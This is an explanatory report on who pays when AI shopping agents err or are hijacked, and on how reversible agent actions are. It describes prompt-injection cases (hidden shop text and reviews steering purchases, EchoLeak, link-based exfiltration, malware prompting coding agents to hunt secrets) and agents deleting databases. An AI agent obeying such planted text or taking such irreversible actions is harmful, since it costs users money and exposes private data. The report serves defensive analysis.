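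- The agent misreads the model number and buys $60 of ink for a Model 420.
- A shop has hidden text in its web page telling agents to choose its products. The agent pays the shop $95 for refilled cartridges of another make, which the visible part of the page describes accurately.
- A thief has hidden text in a product review. It makes the agent buy $900 of gift cards from an honest shop and email the codes to him.

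### Did Maya authorise the payment?

For debit cards in the US, unauthorised payments are defined in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a customer who lends her card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if the borrower spends more than she allowed, until she tells the bank that the borrower may no longer use the card. If an AI agent counts as a borrower, Maya would have to pay for the gift cards.

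The US law firm Goodwin takes roughly that view in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It considers the position between customers and banks largely settled: a customer who gives her credentials to a person or an AI is responsible for what follows unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. But Chargeflow cites a second law firm and a bankers' association that both treat it as an open question whether software can be a "person" with authority.

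Goodwin's analysis deals with agents that make poor choices, such as booking a flight connection too short to catch. The customer has a better argument if the agent was hijacked. Maya authorized the agent but not the thief, so she could say that the thief made the purchase, using the agent as his tool. The bank could reply that a customer who lends her card is responsible for what the borrower buys, even if someone tricks the borrower. It could also point to Anna, who lost her usual right to a refund because she sent the money herself. But Anna did approve her £6,000 payment, whereas Maya never approved the purchase of $900 of gift cards.

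The argument is much weaker for the refilled cartridges, because Maya did authorise the agent to buy ink for up to $100, and it bought ink for $95.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which has a broader test. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means the customer's conduct gave others good reason to think the agent could act for her, whatever limits she set in private. A shop that receives a valid card credential from a recognised agent could argue that it had good reason to think so.

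However, credit card law also lets Maya dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. She doesn't have to show that anyone lacked authority. Goodwin expects some customers to do this just because they dislike what the agent chose, and expects merchants to bear the cost.

### What regulators have decided

Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026, and says the apparent-authority test is untested for them. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed.

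UK law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way she had agreed with her payment provider, and it lets someone else start the payment for her. But it is hard to decide whether her consent covered a particular purchase. In July 2026 the Treasury conceded that the existing rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. In its consultation *Modernising payment services regulation*, the Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury hadn't published a response by mid-November.

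The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, with an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a set price) or none, and would keep their consumer rights even if they chose none. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a chargeback, and Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

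### Visa's clause on cardholder responsibility

The card networks have moved faster than regulators. Visa released its framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes the version that makes up section 4.1.23 of Visa's October 24 rulebook.

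Under that section, a company that provides a purchasing agent must verify the cardholder's identity and get her consent before storing her card. Her instructions must have an expiry date, and the agent may buy only within the criteria she set. The order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days, the same time an issuer has to open a fraud dispute.

Clause 4.1.23.10 then makes the cardholder responsible for any action the agent provider takes. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes the wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, the clause makes the $900 of gift cards Maya's own purchase. Visa's zero-liability promise covers only unauthorised purchases, so it would no longer help her.

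The clause may not reach that far in practice. Visa says the rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system, and it refers cardholders with payment questions to their issuers. Maya hasn't signed the rulebook, so the clause doesn't obviously bind her unless her agreement with her issuer contains something similar. A network rule can't remove rights that federal law gives her. She could also argue that the thief, not the provider, bought the gift cards.

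Zero liability is also a rule for issuers, at least in the rulebook that Visa (2024) published before adding the agent provisions. An issuer handling Maya's claim would therefore have one Visa rule that favours her and another that favours rejecting the claim. According to Chargeflow, Visa hasn't explained how an issuer should weigh the new clause, and the section contains no dispute procedure.

The section also treats the two sides unevenly. Visa forbids an agent from going outside the cardholder's criteria, such as by buying gift cards when she asked for ink. Visa can disqualify the provider for this, but doing so doesn't repay anyone.

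### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents when the law firm FBT Gibbons reviewed them in spring 2026. Mastercard instead runs a programme called Agent Pay, which issues card tokens to registered agents. Its published principles call for clear user intent, secure credentials and verifiable agents. In September it added a score, now being tested in the US, that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment. Chargeflow found nothing in these documents about who pays when a purchase goes wrong, so disputes fall back on the ordinary rules. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* likewise describes liability as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

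American Express has promised the most. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection applies to US credit cards that the company itself issues. The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted, and the customer must have authenticated that record. She must also try to return the purchase first, if possible.

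Any purchase that deviates from the recorded intent counts as an eligible error, and the cover includes other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The published terms describe a future benefit, and American Express can change them at any time.

The terms mention error but not attacks. A hijacked agent's purchases would still fit the description, because the refilled cartridges of another make and the $900 of gift cards both deviate from what Maya asked for. American Express can offer this protection more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it is often both the network and the issuer, so it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

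### Who pays for the ink and the gift cards

Maya's first step would be to return the Model 420 ink. Claiming that the payment was unauthorised would probably fail, since she did ask the agent to buy ink. She could instead dispute the charge on the grounds that she never agreed to buy that particular ink. Chargeflow expects the shop to bear the loss in such a dispute unless it can show that the order matched both its listing and the customer's instructions. The shop can easily show that the order matched the listing, but it may never have seen the instructions.

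The refilled cartridges also match their listing. Maya's best evidence would be the hidden text, which the shop can delete as soon as it has her money. According to TinyFish, neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agents, so she would have to dispute the charge as a complaint about the product. If she won, the chargeback would fall on the shop that planted the text, a better outcome than in most card fraud. If the shop had closed by then, its acquirer would have to pay. But if a stranger had planted the text to promote an honest shop's cartridges, that shop would lose the money.

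Maya would say that the gift card payment was unauthorised. If her issuer agreed, the shop would normally bear the $900 loss, as with any online fraud, but the issuer typically would if the agent had used an authenticated token from one of the network programmes. If the issuer relied on Visa's clause or on the lent-card reasoning, Maya would pay. The thief would keep the gift cards whoever bore the loss.

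| What the agent bought | Maya's best claim | Who probably pays if it succeeds | Who pays if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 of ink for the wrong printer | A return, or a dispute over what she agreed to buy | Shop | Maya |
| $95 of refilled cartridges | A dispute over the product | Shop, or its acquirer if the shop has closed | Maya |
| $900 of gift cards for a thief | An unauthorised payment | Shop, or the issuer if the agent used an authenticated network token | Maya |

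American Express's cover, once in force, could replace Maya's loss in any of these rows if she met the conditions.

The agent's provider doesn't appear in the table, because card rules give it no liability for chargebacks. Maya could bring a claim against the provider under their contract. Goodwin expects the result of such a claim to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Large merchants may be able to negotiate contracts that make the provider cover such losses, but small ones have less leverage.

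This leaves little of the loss with the company that can do most to make the agent harder to hijack. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) proposes deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and cites the shift to chip cards as a precedent. When hidden text hijacks an agent, that would often be the agent's provider, though a shop that lets strangers post unchecked reviews could also help prevent it.

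Merchants also risk exceeding the card networks' monitoring limits, because disputes over agent purchases count towards them. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders. If agents placed 20% of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, the overall rate would rise to 1.68%, above Visa's 1.5% limit for merchants. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent orders. Steele (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers have banned agents altogether.

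### Why 3-D Secure struggles with agents

Passing a 3-D Secure check would move a fraud loss from the shop to the issuer, but an agent often can't pass one. FBT Gibbons explains that the issuer's server can use up to 150 pieces of data to decide whether a payment looks safe. An agent typically connects from a data centre, and it doesn't type at human speed or touch a screen. The server treats these as signs of fraud and requires a challenge, such as a fingerprint or a code sent by text message. The agent can't provide either, so the payment times out.

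Card rules also assume that either the customer or the merchant starts each payment. If the customer starts it, she should be there to authenticate. A merchant can charge her later in her absence, as with a subscription, but it has to link the charge to an earlier payment she authenticated. If Maya's agent waits two weeks for a price to drop and then buys from a shop she has never used, the purchase fits neither case, because she isn't there to authenticate it and has no earlier payment to that shop.

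One workaround lets a payment platform authenticate later purchases without the cardholder if it links them to an approval she gave earlier. Another is an exemption for corporate cards, including virtual ones. FBT Gibbons points out that neither was designed for consumers' shopping agents, and that approval rates vary with how strictly each issuer applies its checks. Britain has the same problem with strong customer authentication, which Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* describes as "not well suited to autonomous agents".

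A shop also loses much of its usual evidence when an agent buys something. The internet address and device details belong to the agent's provider, and there may be no browsing history to show that a person chose the product.

### Limited tokens and signed messages

Payment companies are building replacements for these checks. The simplest is a token that works only for a particular purchase. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, the agent gets a token valid for one merchant and one cart total. If Maya's token is good for $60 at an ink shop, an agent that obeys the thief can't use it to buy $900 of gift cards somewhere else.

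That protection depends on who sets the limits. If the hijacked agent can request a new token for $900 at the gift-card shop, the token will permit the wrong purchase. A system that the planted text can't influence has to compare each request with Maya's $100 limit.

Visa's tokens keep the real card number away from the agent and are tied to particular devices and applications, according to PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf*. Someone who copied a token would therefore have trouble spending it from another machine. But an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to copy the token, because the hijacked agent already holds it.

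Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell approved agents from hostile bots. The agent attaches to its request a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* set out which fields the agent must sign and how a merchant checks the agent's intent. Each signature works only once, for one merchant and within a limited time. The request also carries data that links the agent to an existing customer and to the payment credentials.

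Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on what the customer approved, which it records in signed mandates. FBT Gibbons describes an intent mandate, which records what she wants and on what conditions, and a cart mandate for the particular purchase. Chargeflow, writing later in the year, describes a checkout mandate, which records the purchase details and her consent, and a payment mandate, which approves a specific amount. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, in April 2026. A newer version supports purchases while the customer is away.

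### What a signature proves

FBT Gibbons says AP2's mandates counter prompt injections that alter the agent's purchasing instructions during the handoff between systems. This is true when the attack changes a mandate after it is signed. If Maya signs a mandate for ink at up to $100 and someone changes the amount to $900 before it reaches the shop, the signature no longer matches and the shop can reject the order.

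But planted text usually works earlier, while the agent is deciding what to buy. Suppose Maya signs a mandate for "ink for a Model 240, up to $100" and leaves the agent to shop alone. The agent reads the hidden text and picks the $95 refilled cartridges, which fit her printer. Every signature check passes even though an attacker chose the product, because the agent and the mandate are genuine and the price is within the limit.

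A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a message and that nobody changed it afterwards. As Wagman argues, it can't show that the agent understood the customer or acted in her interest. The rates at which attackers hijack agents in tests therefore still matter. Gray Swan's tests didn't involve signed mandates, but a mandate wouldn't stop an agent from obeying an attacker's text. It would only block purchases that visibly break the mandate's terms.

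Signatures are much more useful in the gift card case. A $900 order for gift cards contradicts a mandate for $100 of ink, so a payment system that compared the two would refuse it. If the order went through anyway, the mismatch would be strong evidence that Maya hadn't authorised it.

A more detailed mandate would catch more attacks. If Maya's mandate had specified the manufacturer's own ink, the refilled cartridges would have failed the check too. But customers rarely think of every condition in advance, and writing a full specification for each errand would make an agent much less convenient.

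### Approving each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

For now, OpenAI checks with the customer every time an agent makes a purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, opened to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro on November 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet to require a security check for every agent purchase.

*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a customer pays through an agent. She adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the card she has chosen, and approves with her face, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. The charge goes to the real card.

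Maya would almost certainly refuse $900 of gift cards if she saw them on the screen. She might notice that the ink was for a Model 420. She would be less likely to question $95 of cartridges that fit her printer, particularly if she had approved dozens of sensible purchases. The screen also has to show the shop's actual order, since a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

A user's approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to dispute. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that approval creates a record of the purchase the user authorised. Chargeflow advises merchants to show that the order matches this record, as their best proof that the buyer agreed. Under the wallet's terms, the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details the customer saw, and the wallet requests approval again if an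 important detail changes. Customers keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes, but OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it.

Approval doesn't guarantee that the payment will go through. Pogorelec reports that some shops' fraud filters may still block the agent because the shops set them up to stop automated buying. In its guidance, OpenAI asks shops to recognise signed requests from agents, and the company is working with several fraud-screening companies on the same problem.

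The security check for every purchase may also be temporary. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases that customers approve in advance, though it has given no date. Wagman thinks the change is inevitable and welcome, because an agent that has to ask each time only speeds up checkout. With advance approval, Maya would depend on her written instructions and spending limit to stop the $95 purchase.

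### Paying with x402

An agent doesn't have to pay by card. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, created x402 for automatic payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers reserved for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the website replies with the code and a price. The agent can then send a signed payment without a person being involved, and the website supplies what the agent requested.

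The payment settles at once, and FBT Gibbons finds no mechanism that entitles a consumer, issuer or merchant to reverse it. If Maya's agent had paid for the gift cards this way, there would be no issuer to credit her account or acquirer to collect the money from the shop. She would lose the $900 unless the shop chose to refund her or she could recover it from the agent's provider.

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only when a court, the police or another government body requests it. That makes a freeze more like the FBI's procedure for stolen wire transfers than like a chargeback. It might help with a large theft that the victim noticed quickly, but it is of little use for a small purchase, such as an agent buying the wrong ink.

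The best protection is to limit what the agent can spend. If Maya puts $20 in the agent's wallet and doesn't let it take more, she can lose at most $20. A small balance suits payments of a few cents for a news article or a database search, which would never be worth disputing on a card. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, because planted text that made an agent pay 2 cents 10,000 times would cost her $200.

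## Which agent actions can be undone?

A spending limit caps how much Maya can lose through her agent's payments, but the agent can do a lot of damage without spending anything. Suppose she also uses it at the small design firm where she works, where it can open files, book travel and send email. Planted text could make the agent misuse any of these abilities, and some of the damage would be much harder to repair than the rest.

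| What the agent does | What recovery would take | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a client's contract | Nothing, as long as the contents go no further | Nothing has changed |
| Edits a private file after saving a copy | Putting the copy back | Restoration |
| Books a hotel room nobody wants | Cancelling it and paying a $40 fee | Compensation |
| Deletes the only copy of last year's invoices | Rebuilding them from emails and bank statements | A partial replacement |
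| Emails the client list to a stranger | No later step can recall it | Payment for the harm |

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from download figures that tools that modify something rose from 27% of agent tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Many of these tools only edit files, so not all of the increase is in dangerous actions. But Stein also cites cases in which agents deleted live databases by mistake and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a good backup, but it can't make exposed records private again.

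### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for putting things back exactly as they were:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

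Suppose the agent changes the price in a draft contract from $4,000 to $400. If the firm's software kept the old version, Maya can restore it in seconds. If the agent also removed her permission to edit the file, she has to wait for the colleague who manages the firm's user accounts to give it back. And if the client has already read the lower price and signed, restoring the file corrects only the firm's copy. A log of every change would show Maya the old price, but it wouldn't restore her permission or undo the client's signature.

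Undoing an action usually requires a record made beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several agents, points out that a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. The command that deleted a database, for example, is not enough to reconstruct it.

Whether a record exists can also depend on details few users would think about. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's reopen command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty one. All three browsers lost the unsaved draft in a rich-text editor, the kind with bold and italics. An agent that knows only the name of the command therefore can't tell whether closing a tab will destroy a draft.

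### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, turned these ideas into five classes and used them to classify 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely | 333 |
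| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class and 31 (15%) are restorable. The irreversible count is on the high side because each tool's starting class reflects the worst it can do. A tool that can make any change to a database starts in R4, although Waghmare and Sufi easily reversed some of its changes when they had saved the old values. Separate rules can lower the class for a particular use of a tool.

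An action in a high class is not necessarily serious. An email telling a stranger where Maya is having lunch can't be undone, but it hardly matters. A hospital could restore a deleted appointment schedule within an hour, but patients could still come to harm in the meantime. An agent's permissions therefore have to reflect both the harm an action could cause and the chance of undoing the action.

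Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted actions instead of tools and found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself assigned those labels, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. The result is far more reassuring than the figure for tools, but the two don't conflict, since agents spend most of their time on routine steps.

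Anthropic's 0.8% is a reasonable guide to how often an agent takes an irreversible action during normal work, but a poor guide to the risk from hijacking, because an attacker doesn't choose actions in proportion to how often people use them. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and eight of them are emails to customers, the attacker needs only the email tool. For hijacking, which tools the agent can use matters more than how often it normally uses them.

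### How reliable are the labels?

The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft on 75, was higher on 67 and lower on six. A match rate of 51% looks poor, but nearly all the disagreement was in the middle of the scale:

| Draft class | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher | Lower |
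|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | – |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | – | 4 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it had a far larger share of difficult cases than the registry does. With the registry's mix of classes, about 74% of the ratings would have matched.

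The most troubling result is for restorable tools. Sufi agreed with the draft on only one of the 31 tools that were supposed to allow exact restoration. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and who might already have seen the change. For example, editing a shared task list may send an automatic notice to everyone who follows it. The draft labels are based only on whether the list itself can return to its earlier state, but a stricter reviewer may count the notice as a disclosure.

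This review is weak evidence that either set of labels is right. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can save its results to a file. Independent reviewers might agree with each other more, or less. The review does show that "restorable" depends on assumptions that a one-word label leaves out.

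### Is a sent email irreversible?

Other researchers divide actions in much the same way but disagree about messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers what happens when a user changes her mind while an agent is still working. It sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. It has no separate class for recovery that needs outside help.

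Reading a file, booking a ticket with a cancellation fee and deleting unique data without a backup fall into matching classes in both systems, but sending an email does not. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software, also treats a mistaken notice as something a cancellation message can offset. *CoAgent*, by contrast, lists external email alongside payments as operations that have no reverse "at any cost". *POLAR* (2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 instead of classing it as reversible or irreversible. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, and one that a later step can offset loses part of it, so a weight of 1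 with a 20% loss becomes 0.8. An action with an external side effect scores zero.

The disagreement comes from the systems' different goals. For Zhai and colleagues, compensation works if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. If an agent has invited 20 people to an indoor dinner and the host then decides on a barbecue, a second email fixes nearly everything. But if the agent has emailed the client list to a stranger, a correction is useless, and the clients' opinions matter as well as Maya's because they never agreed to the disclosure.

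Each classification can therefore be right for some emails. The stricter classification is the safer default for an agent that might be hijacked, because the attacker decides what the email contains. However, it also requires the agent to ask permission to send many harmless messages.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can't remove this limit. A better planner may send fewer mistaken emails, but it still can't take back an email once it's sent. The remedy is to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last. If Maya's email program held each message for ten minutes, she could cancel it before anyone outside saw it. The researchers tested their approach only with simulated tools, so no real recipient had to interpret a correction.

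### When undoing erases someone else's work

Restoring even a perfect copy of an earlier state can erase legitimate work done since. Suppose planted text makes Maya's agent change a supplier's bank details in a shared file on Monday evening. On Tuesday morning her colleague Tom adds 30 new suppliers to the file. At noon Maya notices the false bank details and restores Monday afternoon's copy, which corrects the details but deletes the suppliers Tom added.

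This case can meet all three conditions for exact restoration. The software kept the old version, Maya may edit the file, and Tom isn't an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the protection of later work as a separate requirement, and they tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit:

| Method | Nobody else has edited | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
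| Restore the whole saved copy | Works | Erases the later work | Erases the later work |
| Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Works | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Compare versions and remove only the agent's edit | Works | Works and keeps the later work | Stops and leaves the file alone |

The last method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. In Maya's case, it would correct the bank details and keep Tom's 30 suppliers. If Tom had also edited the line with the bank details, the software would stop and let a person decide.

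The result for a database was more worrying. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with the new row. Because the database then matched its original state exactly, a check that only compared the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

The same problem arose in Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their changes. The agent saved a change, and then a colleague saved another. The command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's change in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

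These were small tests on a few invented files and databases, with one edit at a time. They show that a simple undo can destroy later work, but not how often it would in a real office. The risk presumably grows the longer the damage goes unnoticed and the more people share the file.

### Why disclosure can't be undone

Once an outsider has read a document, no copy, permission or comparison of versions can make it secret again. Maya can ask the stranger to delete the client list, but she can't check that he did, or that he hadn't already sent it to someone else. Resetting the agent doesn't help either. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has a separate category for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state but the effect may already have reached the outside world.

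Money is also a poorer remedy here than it is for card fraud. A refund replaces what a cardholder lost, because the loss was money. If a clinic's agent sends a patient's diagnosis to her employer and the clinic pays her $10,000, she may welcome the payment, but her employer still knows the diagnosis. A court or an insurer can put a dollar value on the harm but can't restore her privacy.

Some leaks are easier to contain than others. If an agent reveals a password, the owner can change it, much as an issuer can cancel a stolen card number. If nobody has used the password yet, the leak may do no damage. A diagnosis, a client list or an unpublished design can't be replaced.

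In the EchoLeak demonstration, researchers showed that planted text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant with access to a company's internal documents, leak private data without the user doing anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence of malicious use. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists the attack as one that criminals could automate.

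According to Willison (2025), the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and the fix was in place by June 11. Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen other products. If a criminal had found the flaw between the report and the fix, the fix would have prevented further thefts but wouldn't have recovered the documents already stolen.

Criminals have also used agents in a real theft. In August 2025, according to Kaspersky, attackers released altered versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, that stole secrets from developers' computers. If a coding agent was installed, the malware prompted it to search for cryptocurrency wallets, access keys and other sensitive data. The instructions came from malware already on the computer rather than from a web page or email, so this wasn't a typical prompt injection, but it shows that thieves see an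 agent's access to files as worth exploiting.

### How reading can leak data

An agent can disclose information just by opening a web page, because it has to send the website the address it wants, and that address can contain other information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which planted text tells the agent to load an address with private data, such as the title of a document, added to the end. The attacker, who owns the website, then reads the data in its request log. The user may see nothing, because the request can happen in the background when the agent loads an image.

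ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a later demonstration in which Copilot put a user's data into outgoing requests after the user clicked a link. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too, and ThaiCERT knew of no attacks that used it.

A list of trusted websites doesn't fully solve the problem, because a trusted site may forward the request to another one. OpenAI instead lets its agents automatically load only addresses that a separate web index has already found on the public web. An address that contains Maya's client list is unlikely to be in that index, so the agent has to look elsewhere or the user gets a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company applies the same check to searches by its research agent. The check protects against leaks through the address, but doesn't make the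 page's contents trustworthy.

A tool's "read-only" label can be misleading. Ten tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in the draft irreversible class even though their makers labeled them read-only. A permission system that relied on the makers' labels would let an agent use all ten without asking.

Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's own guard treats every tool that could send data out, including a page visit, as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs, 949 of which contained planted instructions. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They compared different rules by how often each would have paused that action to ask for approval and how often it would have interrupted ordinary work.

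| When the agent has to ask | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| When the new guard requires it | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard paused the 11 extra cases only because it treated page visits as possible leaks. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, it paused only 18 harmful actions, the same as the simpler rule. The extra coverage added nine requests, an increase of about 0.5%.

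The total number of requests is a bigger problem. The guard would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run and interrupted 85% of the ordinary runs that had succeeded. If one task in 10,000 contained an attack, users would face nearly 16,000 requests to approve harmless actions for each attacked task. After approving that many, they may well approve the harmful action too.

The guard's perfect score covers only 29 cases, so its true failure rate could plausibly be almost 10% even if those cases were a random sample. They weren't, because the researchers left out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to one action. All the recordings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models resist many of the attacks that worked on it, and those that still succeed may use different actions. The researchers also didn't rerun the agents or ask anyone to approve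 or refuse a request, so the results don't show how many thefts the pauses would have prevented.

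## How do undo systems for agents work, and how well?

Maya's firm could let the agent act and repair any damage afterwards, instead of asking her to approve every risky step. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *GoEx*, arguing that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the command that would produce it. An agent could therefore act first, as long as the user can undo the result or knows that the damage is limited. Their software handles web services, databases and files, but they published no measurements of how well it works.

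Undo has received little attention since. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 (6%) offer any kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that correct an agent's own memory or back out of a half-finished task. Systems that reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, are even rarer.

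Suppose Maya asks her agent to arrange a visit to a client in Chicago. The agent buys a $400 flight for Thursday, moves a team meeting in her calendar, and emails the client to confirm. It has misread the client's message, and the visit should be a week later. Four kinds of undo would leave her in different positions:

| Mechanism | Flight | Calendar | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: put back a saved copy | Stays booked | Goes back, if the copy includes it | Stays sent |
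| Saga: run a compensating step for each action | The agent cancels it for a fee | The agent moves the meeting back | The agent sends a correction |
| Hold: delay each action | Maya can stop the purchase | Maya can stop the change | Maya can stop the message |
| Gate: refuse actions with no known way back | Goes ahead if cancelling is cheap enough | Goes ahead | The agent can't send it |

### Snapshots

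*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot each time the model makes a decision. Each snapshot contains the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results it has seen so far. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier snapshot and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

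The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with between five and 12 requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and 87.8% when it could rewind. They also continued each of 50 failed runs both ways. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, and carrying on rescued 8%.

One task shows why rewinding helps. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files that were meant to be faulty. When it continued without rewinding, it made new faulty files that didn't match the originals. When it rewound, it recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs.

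Rewinding needs to restore both the agent's context and the files. Restoring only the context reduced success to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. The agent was working from a record that no longer matched the files.

Maya's trip would create the same mismatch, because AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services, so the flight would stay booked, the email would stay sent, and her calendar, if it is kept online, would stay changed. After a rewind, the agent would know about the booking only if its note mentioned it.

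### Sagas

Two database researchers, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, introduced sagas in 1987 for long jobs that can't keep everything locked until they finish. Each step, *T*, takes effect immediately and has a compensating step, *C*. If the fourth step fails, the system works backwards through the first three:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

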